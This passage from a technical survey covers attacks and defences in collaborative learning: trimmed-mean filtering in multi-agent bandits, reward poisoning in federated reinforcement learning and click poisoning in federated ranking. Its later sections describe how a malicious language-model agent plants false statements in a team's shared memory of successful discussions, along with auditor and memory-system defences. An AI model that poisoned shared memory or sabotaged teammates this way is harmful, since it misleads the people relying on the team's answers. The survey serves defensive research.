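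After T pulls, an agent's average has an error of order 1/√T, so corrupted agents can hide a gap of order α/√T for the whole run, which adds up to a loss of order α√T over T rounds. Mitra and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable for any number of agents, at least for methods that assign the same arm to every agent in each round. It is small in absolute terms, since α√T is only about 32 with α = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds.

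*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) does not require the server to know what share of the agents is corrupted. In its model, each agent gets a new set of options in every round, drawn from a distribution that all agents share. The server takes the geometric median of the agents' summaries, which is the point with the smallest average distance to them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The algorithm works if fewer than half of the agents are corrupted, and it communicates about √T times.

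The regret of a team of M agents is of order d · M · T^(3/4). With T = 100,000, T^(3/4) is about 5,600 and √T about 316, so an agent with reliable data might do better alone. But the attacker may corrupt an agent in only some rounds, and regret includes every round in which the agent is not under attack. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that without communication, the team's regret can then be at least of order αMT. If the server knows that α is small, a version that averages the agents in groups and then takes the geometric median brings the bound closer to √T.

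### How DeMABAR filters reports

DeMABAR, by Hu and colleagues, adds trimming to BARBAR's epochs and works without a server. An agent's neighbourhood is itself and every agent within w links. All agents use the same α, the largest corrupted share of a neighbourhood that the filter should tolerate. During each epoch, the agents explore as in MA-BARBAT. At the end, each agent sends its neighbourhood its total reward and planned number of pulls for each arm, which takes w rounds. It then filters the reports it has received and updates its gap estimates.

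For each arm, the filter first drops agents that planned too few pulls. If less than a fraction 1 − 2α of the neighbourhood remains, it restores them all and lowers the required number of pulls to the smallest number any of them planned. It then discards equal numbers of the highest and lowest reported averages until a fraction 1 − 2α of the neighbourhood is left, and takes the mean of those. If all twenty agents in a neighbourhood remain and α = 0.1, it discards the two highest and two lowest averages and takes the mean of the other sixteen.

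Unlike this description, the printed pseudocode drops agents with too many planned pulls instead of too few. It also makes each epoch twice as long as the one before, while the proofs require it to be four times as long.

### When the size of the attack stops mattering

Theorem 1 covers attackers who falsify rewards. If they corrupt at most a share α of each neighbourhood, the proof bounds the regret of every agent at order

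1/(1 − 2α) × [ log²(MT) · (sum of 1/gap) / v + K log(MT) · log(1/Δ) / (v_min · Δ) ].

Here v is the smallest neighbourhood size among the agent and everyone in its neighbourhood, v_min is the smallest neighbourhood size in the whole network, and Δ is the smallest gap. In a fully connected team, v and v_min both equal M.

This bound does not depend on the corruption budget C, so if an attacker tampers with one of twenty agents, the guarantee is the same whether it subtracts 6 or 6 million from that agent's rewards. The guarantee also covers the attacked agent, because its own average is only one of the twenty reports it filters. Hu and colleagues state that even an attacker who sees each choice before acting cannot force linear regret in this case, whereas the defences in the previous section assume that the attacker acts before the agent chooses.

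If the attacker corrupts more than a share α, the bound gains a term of order C / ((1 − 2α) · v_min). The epochs then limit the damage, as they do in MA-BARBAT. In a fully connected team with α = 0.1, an attacker must corrupt at least three of twenty agents, or eleven of a hundred, before this term applies. To force linear regret on the whole team, an attacker that moves first also needs a budget of order MT.

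A large team offers less protection when the network is sparse. If an agent has four neighbours and α = 0.2, the filter tolerates one corrupted agent among these five, so an attacker can exceed the filter's limit by corrupting two of them, even in a team of thousands.

Theorem 2 covers Byzantine agents and gives normal agents a bound of the same form. It requires w = 1, meaning that agents listen only to direct neighbours, because a Byzantine agent could alter messages it passes on.

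### What the protection costs

The team has to choose α in advance. If α is too low, an attacker can exceed it, and if it is too high, the agents discard honest data. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) is 1.25 at α = 0.1, 2 at 0.25, 5 at 0.4 and 50 at 0.49.

Like the bounds of BARBAR's other successors, DeMABAR's bound has an extra logarithmic factor compared with UCB's. With 100,000 rounds, α = 0.1 and constants left out, the first term of DeMABAR's bound is smaller than the bound for a single UCB learner only if the team is fully connected and has about two dozen agents or more. Because of the constants, twenty agents with five arms and a gap of 0.1 would divide their pulls evenly for about 4.3 million rounds of a ten-million-round run before they began to favour the best arm.

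Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound, which Hu and colleagues restate as log T · (sum of 1/gap), divided by both 1 − 2α and the size of the agent's neighbourhood. The upper bound has an extra logarithm and a second term, and it depends on the smallest neighbourhood nearby instead of the agent's own. Whether a better algorithm could match the lower bound is an open question.

The factor 1/v in the upper bound probably fails for very large neighbourhoods with a fixed share of corrupted agents. For a given T and gap, the upper bound shrinks towards zero as v grows, but the lower bound found by Mitra and colleagues does not. That lower bound doesn't strictly apply to DeMABAR, because its agents choose arms independently, but DeMABAR's trimmed mean has the same kind of bias as the median. If 10% of the agents report very low values and the filter discards 10% at each end, it removes the false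 reports and the highest honest ones. With normally distributed errors, the remaining reports average about 0.21 standard deviations too low, whatever the team's size.

The proof doesn't account for this bias because it treats the surviving reports as if the filter had selected them regardless of their values. A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm's constants are large enough to offset the bias in teams of up to a few hundred agents. In much larger teams, each agent would have to pull every arm more often than DeMABAR specifies, which would reduce the gain from sharing.

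Even with this error, the size of a lie does not matter, because the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest averages as long as the number of corrupted agents does not exceed the filter's limit.

### How DeMABAR performed

In the centralised comparison described in the previous section, DeMABAR had lower regret than all the other algorithms, both when the adversary could corrupt every agent and when it concentrated on three of ten, with budgets of up to 16,000. DeMABAR also had the lowest regret on a sparse network, where the comparison left out DRAA and MA-BARBAT because they don't suit such networks. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm had nearly linear regret when the adversary attacked all agents, a case it was not designed for.

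These results are hard to interpret because the experiment must have differed from its description. As described, the adversary changes a good arm's reward to 0 whenever the reward is 1. But the arms' average rewards are at most 0.9 and individual rewards barely vary around them, so a reward of 1 would practically never occur. The experiment almost certainly also used smaller constants than the theorem, because with the theorem's constants the agents would still have been dividing their pulls evenly after all 50,000 rounds.

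In a further test, two agents were Byzantine, and no normal agent had more than one of them as a neighbour. In one attack, the Byzantine agents reported the opposite of the truth, such as 0.1 for an arm with an average of 0.9, and exaggerated their number of pulls. In the other, they added a random bias to each arm. DeMABAR again did best, but agents that ran an FTRL method alone did about as well. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for collaboration to show its advantage. The test therefore supports the claim that DeMABAR withstands Byzantine agents, but provides little evidence that sharing is worthwhile when they are present.

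### The methods compared

The table gives the order of growth of an honest agent's gain. Methods that exchange averages or totals assume a homogeneous team because agents can trim reports about an arm only if several of them have tried it.

| Method | What agents share | Corruption tolerated | Gain from collaboration | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, Vial and colleagues (2020) | arm numbers | any number; useful if m is small compared with K | explores m + K/n arms instead of K | about √T requests per agent with the phases above |
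| Refined blocking, Vial and colleagues (2022) | arm numbers | any number, if honest agents are connected | explores (malicious neighbours + K/n) arms instead of K | far fewer than T requests per agent |
| Zhu and colleagues | averages and counts | f neighbours, known; gain guaranteed with 3f + 1 neighbours | constant factor, at most 4 | every round |
| Mitra and colleagues | estimated weights | known share below 1/2 | regret multiplied by α + 1/√M | about log(MT) exchanges with the server |
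| Jadbabaie and colleagues | summaries of features and rewards | unknown share below 1/2 | T^(3/4) where isolated agents may have linear regret | about √T exchanges with the server |
| DeMABAR, Hu and colleagues | totals and planned pulls | known share below 1/2 of each neighbourhood | regret divided by (1 − 2α)v, with an extra logarithm | about M log(MT) broadcasts |

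## Do the findings hold in reinforcement learning, ranking and language-model agents?

Experiments in reinforcement learning and search ranking show, as the bandit results do, that a corrupted minority can badly mislead a team that averages its members' reports, and that discarding outlying reports prevents much of the damage. Discarding them can also make an unattacked team perform worse. Teams of language-model agents that share a memory retrieve stored text instead of averaging numbers, so they are vulnerable for a different reason. None of these studies tests whether the total cost of an attack stays flat as the team grows.

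### False rewards in federated reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, an agent's choice affects only its immediate reward, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the state, or situation, in which the agent chooses next. For example, a delivery robot that turns left reaches a different street than if it had turned right. The agent therefore learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. In federated reinforcement learning, agents practise the same task separately and send a server what they have learned, such as neural network weights. The server averages the weights and returns the result.

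*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) is an early study of attacks on such teams. The attacker changes the rewards that a few agents observe, and these agents then train honestly on false data, like the attacked agents in Zuo and colleagues' model. At each step of local training, the attacker shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers the agent's objective fastest. A budget limits the size of each shift.

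When the agents used the simpler of two learning algorithms, attacking a single agent with a budget of 1 could degrade the shared policy only in teams of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. With a budget of 100, attacking one agent was enough in teams of at least 100. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a budget of 1 also worked in every team size from four to 100 if the attacker controlled a fixed proportion of the agents.

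This fits the arithmetic of averaging, since each agent's weights count for 1/M of the average. In a larger team, the attacker therefore has to falsify one agent's rewards more heavily or reach more agents. The flat-cost theorem for CO-UCB needs only one agent because the deduction can grow with the team. Ma and colleagues' own theorem instead assumes a fixed budget and covers one poisoned agent in one round. The largest performance drop it guarantees is proportional to 1/M², so going from four agents to 100 divides that guarantee by 625, if everything else stays the same.

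As a defence, Ma and colleagues had the server test each submitted policy and weight it by its average reward. If one policy earns 90 and the other 10, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. In tests with two agents, the defence recovered part of the lost reward, but the total stayed clearly below that of training without an attack. The team also remained vulnerable on HalfCheetah, a difficult simulated running task.

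The formula also gives the worse policy more weight when both rewards are negative. If the two policies earn −50 and −150, dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Early policies on HalfCheetah often earn negative rewards, which may partly explain the weak result there.

### Averaging before trimming

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, give a defence with a proof. Their corrupted agents know everything about the task and the algorithm and can send the server any numbers. The team uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every pair of state and action. The correct value satisfies

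value(state, action) = average reward + γ · average of the best value in the next state,

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm works in epochs.

1. The server sends every agent the current table.
2. Each agent acts for a fixed number of steps without changing the table. For each step, it records the reward plus γ times the highest table value in the next state.
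3. The agent averages its records for each pair and sends the averages to the server.
4. For each pair, the server takes a trimmed mean of the agents' averages and moves the table entry towards it.

In ordinary federated Q-learning, agents update their own tables many times between exchanges, so the honest tables drift apart and false values can be hard to tell from honest ones. Here the honest agents all estimate the same quantity from many samples, so their reports lie close together and a false report that isn't trimmed can do little harm. The number of exchanges grows only as log(MT)/(1 − γ).

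If α is the corrupted share of the agents and T the number of samples per agent, the largest error in the table is at most of order

[ 1/√M + α · √log(1/α) ] / √(λT),

leaving out the other logarithms and the factors for γ and the size of the rewards. λ is the smallest share of an agent's samples that falls on any one pair. The table shows the part in square brackets, which would be 1 for a single honest agent.

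| Agents | None corrupted | 0.25% corrupted | 1% corrupted | 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.121 | 0.252 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.177 |
| 4,800 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.166 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.153 |

If 10% of the agents are corrupted, increasing the team from 100 agents to a million reduces the bound by only about 40%. Taking four times as many samples per agent halves the whole bound, regardless of the team's size. Mitra and colleagues found a similar limit to the benefit of adding agents in linear bandits.

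The floor applies to any algorithm. Maity and Mitra prove this with a task that has one state and one action, so the server only has to estimate one average reward, as it would for a single bandit arm. Each agent is corrupted with probability α, and the corrupted agents send rewards that make two slightly different tasks look identical. For at least one of the two tasks, any method has at least a 25% chance of an error of order α/√T, even if the server sees every raw reward.

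The upper and lower bounds depend on α and T in nearly the same way, but they differ in γ and λ. The upper bound contains 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2), which is about 32 times larger at γ = 0.9 than the 1/(1 − γ) in the lower bound. The lower bound also doesn't include λ, which appears in the upper bound.

The guarantee needs a large team, and the server must know an upper limit on α in advance. For a table of 148 entries, 100,000 samples per agent and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem requires at least 44 agents. If some agents never visit certain pairs, the smallest number of agents that visit any one pair replaces M. The rarest arm similarly limits DRAA's protection in a heterogeneous team. Corrupted agents must also be fewer than half of those that visit each pair.

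The proof first assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a real trajectory resemble each other. The theorem for trajectories therefore requires agents to keep only one step in every τ, so that the samples are nearly independent. In a six-state test, the prescribed τ was 140. With 8,400 steps per agent, the error was 0.02 when agents used every step and 4.98 when they kept one in 140, because each then had only 60 steps.

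### Experiments with thousands of agents

Maity and Mitra first compared trimming with plain averaging on a synthetic task with 2,000 agents and γ = 0.7. Two corrupted agents, 0.1% of the team, made plain averaging useless. If each adds 10,000 to its reports, the average moves by 10, which is as large as the largest reward. Each epoch builds on the values of the last, so the error grows until it settles at 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33, which no true value in the table can exceed. A bandit team has no such feedback, because an arm's average does not depend on the estimates for other arms.

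With trimming, learning remained stable even when 20% of the agents were corrupted. At a corrupted share of 0.25%, it made little difference whether the attackers sent extreme values, reversed the honest average, shifted their reports by one standard deviation, or chose whichever extreme value did more harm at each step. With 25 corrupted agents, the error fell as the team grew from 100 to 500 and then 1,000 agents, since the corrupted share dropped from 25% to 2.5%.

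They then varied the team size and the corrupted share on four standard test environments. The next table shows results for two of them: CliffWalking, where the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and FrozenLake, where it crosses slippery ice. Each figure is the largest error in the value table, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agents | Corrupted | CliffWalking | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.25% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
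| 4,800 | 0.25% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3,200 | none | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 3,200 | 1% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

In all four environments, 4,800 agents with 1% corrupted had a lower error than 1,600 honest agents. In Blackjack, most of the improvement came by 2,400 agents, and the error then levelled off. The Taxi figures are unreliable because the paper gives a higher error for 1,600 honest agents (about 0.51) than for 1,600 agents with 0.25% corrupted (about 0.30).

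These experiments are the best evidence that a larger team can do better even when the corrupted share stays fixed, but they cover a range that favours this result. At 0.25% corruption, the chance term is more than twice the corruption term even with 4,800 agents, so adding agents helps almost as much as it would without an attack. The floor should become obvious only in much larger teams or at higher corrupted shares. The agents also collected just one sample of each pair per epoch, so the averaging in step 3, the algorithm's main innovation, was not tested in any of the four environments.

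The agents also follow fixed rules while they gather data, so false table values do not change which actions they try. Unlike a CO-UCB team, they never abandon an option that looks bad, so an attacker would have to keep lying in every epoch. Maity and Mitra measure error in the table, not regret, so their results do not show how much reward a misled team would lose.

### When agents act wrongly but report truthfully

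Trimming does not help when compromised agents deviate from their assigned actions instead of sending false messages, because there is no false message to discard. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) models a team in which a central planner assigns an action to every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and secretly does something else. If the planner tells a compromised drone to turn right and it turns left, the team observes the true outcome of a manoeuvre that the planner did not assign.

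The planner aims for the highest return it can guarantee against the worst behaviour of the compromised agents. Sun and Wang split the shortfall from this goal into two parts. The first is the guaranteed return minus what the team actually earned. The second, the response gap, is what the team actually earned minus what its policies would have earned under the worst attack. If the compromised drone behaves almost normally while the planner is learning, the planner cannot tell from the data how much harm the drone could do later. In a pair of examples, the first part is zero while the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so no algorithm can rule out a large response gap from such data.

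For the first part, their algorithm has a bound of order

(steps per episode)² × states × √( joint actions × episodes ).

A joint action is one combination of all the agents' actions, so if each agent has two actions, ten agents have 1,024 joint actions and twenty have about a million. The bound grows by a factor of 32 from ten agents to twenty. This factor follows from the formula, and Sun and Wang make no claim about team size. The growth comes from planning over all combinations and is not evidence about the attacker's costs.

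### Poisoned clicks in search ranking

A search engine can learn from its users' clicks how to rank documents. In a federated version, several organisations, such as hospitals searching patient records, train a shared ranker without revealing their queries. Each organisation updates the ranker on its own users' clicks and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them.

In *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, Wang and Zuccon (2023) simulated ten such organisations on four public ranking datasets, with one to four of them malicious. The malicious ones clicked on irrelevant documents and ignored the most relevant ones. The honest users followed one of three patterns. "Perfect" users never click on an irrelevant document, "navigational" users usually stop after finding one good result, and "informational" users click on many documents, including 40% of the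 irrelevant ones they examine.

Two malicious organisations out of ten did significant damage when the honest users were navigational or informational, but the attack needed more malicious organisations when the users were perfect. Noisy clicks make honest updates differ from one another, so false updates have more influence and are harder to recognise. Maity and Mitra's averaging step is based on the same reasoning.

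Clicks can only be 0 or 1, which would explain why the damage depends on the share of malicious agents, as it does for bandits with bounded rewards.

An attacker who changes the weights directly is not bound by this limit. Wang and Zuccon tried two such attacks. The first shifts the weights slightly, within the natural variation between organisations, and it usually did less harm than false clicks. The second, by Fang and colleagues, tailors the false weights to the server's defence. It did the most damage overall, especially when the attackers also knew the honest organisations' updates. With three or four malicious organisations, the attackers no longer needed this knowledge.

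The study compared four defences. The trimmed mean and the median work on each weight separately, while Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole updates. Krum adopts the single update that is closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several of the closest ones. All except the median used the true number of malicious organisations, which a real operator would not know.

Krum improved rankings under false-click attacks on most datasets when at least two organisations were malicious. When only one was malicious, Krum usually discarded more useful information than the attack destroyed. Neither the trimmed mean nor the median helped when users were informational and four organisations were malicious. Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage when the defence was Krum or Multi-Krum than when it was the trimmed mean or the median.

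Wang and Zuccon found that two defences, Krum and the median, produced worse rankings than plain averaging when nobody attacked. Their summary names Krum and the trimmed mean instead, as does *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), so only the result for Krum is consistent. Krum does worse because it keeps one update out of ten, and the team loses what the other nine learned. An organisation with unusual but honest users may also look like an attacker. Wang and Zuccon suggest switching a defence on only after detecting an attack, which would require a reliable detector.

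### False records in a shared memory

Teams of language-model agents increasingly keep records of past tasks and look them up when a similar task arrives. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) studied a team of three agents, one of them malicious. The agents answer multiple-choice questions in two rounds of discussion and decide by majority vote. If the team's answer is correct, the system stores the whole discussion. Before each new question, it gives all three agents the three most similar records.

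The malicious agent wants the team to give a particular wrong answer to a later question. It helps the team answer an earlier question correctly, and adds a false statement about the later one to the discussion. The system then stores this statement as part of the record of a correct answer. In each trial, the team worked through ten earlier questions, and the malicious agent could add its statement to the discussion of up to three of them.

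The next table shows how often the attack made the team give the chosen wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. All agents used gpt-5.4-nano. The three benchmarks cover reasoning in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medical knowledge (MedMCQA), with 100 target questions each.

| Attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in the discussion only | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
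| False record only, malicious agent absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| False record and malicious agent | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, if an auditor flags nothing | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

The agents often rejected a claim when a teammate made it directly but accepted it when it came from the record of a success. Sometimes an agent worked out the correct answer but followed the record anyway. A second model, Gemma4-31B, was better at rejecting direct claims, which succeeded at most 7.6% of the time, but worse at resisting false records. The full attack succeeded in 88% to 93% of cases.

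Two defences partly worked. G-Memory, an existing system that stores and retrieves records more selectively, reduced the attack's success rate to between 22% and 40% for gpt-5.4-nano and to about 50% for Gemma4-31B. The second defence was an auditor, another language model that checked the discussions afterwards for sabotage. It caught most attacks on MMLU-Pro, where it could often check the reasoning, but few on MedMCQA, where it would have needed medical knowledge. Ahn and Chang report the auditor's results only for attacked runs, so the results do not show how often it would accuse an honest agent.

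The set-up favours the attacker in some ways. The malicious agent knows all the questions in advance, and the memory never holds more than ten records. If the agent picked three of the ten questions at random, at least one would be among the three most similar to the target 71% of the time. With 1,000 earlier questions, that chance would be about 0.9%, although an attacker who looked for similar questions would do better. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises a related concern that the injection rates above 95% in earlier work came largely from idealised or controlled settings.

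### Why the bandit formulas do not apply to stored text

A false reward shifts a pooled estimate in proportion to its size, and every later genuine reward dilutes its effect. A false text record has no numerical value to add to a total, and genuine records on other subjects do not weaken it. It may have no effect for a long time and then influence an answer at full strength when a matching question arises.

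On MMLU-Pro, the system stored at least one false record in 98.8% of cases, retrieved one in 86.6% of those, and gave the wrong answer in 38.0% of the cases where it retrieved one. The product of these rates is the attack's 32.5% success rate in the table. Unlike a UCB learner, which keeps returning to a neglected arm, the agents need not keep returning to the false record, so there is no reason to expect a cost of order log T.

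Other experiments confirm that memory poisoning depends heavily on retrieval. In one part of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a memory system retrieved poisoned records for 90–95% of questions close to the attacker's goal but only 3–8% of distant ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison spread through all five memory systems tested, but to very different degrees. In Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from a session before storing them, only about 61% of insertions succeeded, possibly because the extraction drops some details.

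Trimming has no direct equivalent here, because the false record may be the only one in memory that addresses the question.

All the agents read the same records, so adding readers does not weaken a false one, much as all CO-UCB agents share one misleading estimate. But more honest agents might store more good records that compete with the false one for retrieval, and under a majority vote the false record would have to mislead more agents. Ahn and Chang always used three agents, so we cannot tell from their experiments which effect is stronger.

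### Team size and deployed systems

Few of the experiments vary the number of agents.

| Study | Agents | Corrupted agents | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2 to 100 | one, or a fixed proportion | network weights |
| Maity and Mitra | 100 to 6,400 | up to 25% | averages for a value table |
| Wang and Zuccon | 10 | 10% to 40% | ranker weights |
| Ahn and Chang | 3 | one | records of past discussions |

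Maity and Mitra's is the only one from 2025 or 2026 that does so. Its attackers can send numbers of any size without penalty, so it shows how accuracy depends on team size but not how much tampering an attacker needs. A direct test of the flat-cost theorem would run the same attack on teams of different sizes and add up the changes to the rewards. Ma and colleagues come closest with their two budgets, but those budgets limit the change in each training step rather than the total.

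The evidence in these works comes from theorems, simulated environments, simulated clicks and benchmark questions. None of the works documents an attack on a deployed collaborative learner. *Beyond Reward Suppression* gives the example of paid Amazon reviews, which involves a real platform but not a team of learning agents.
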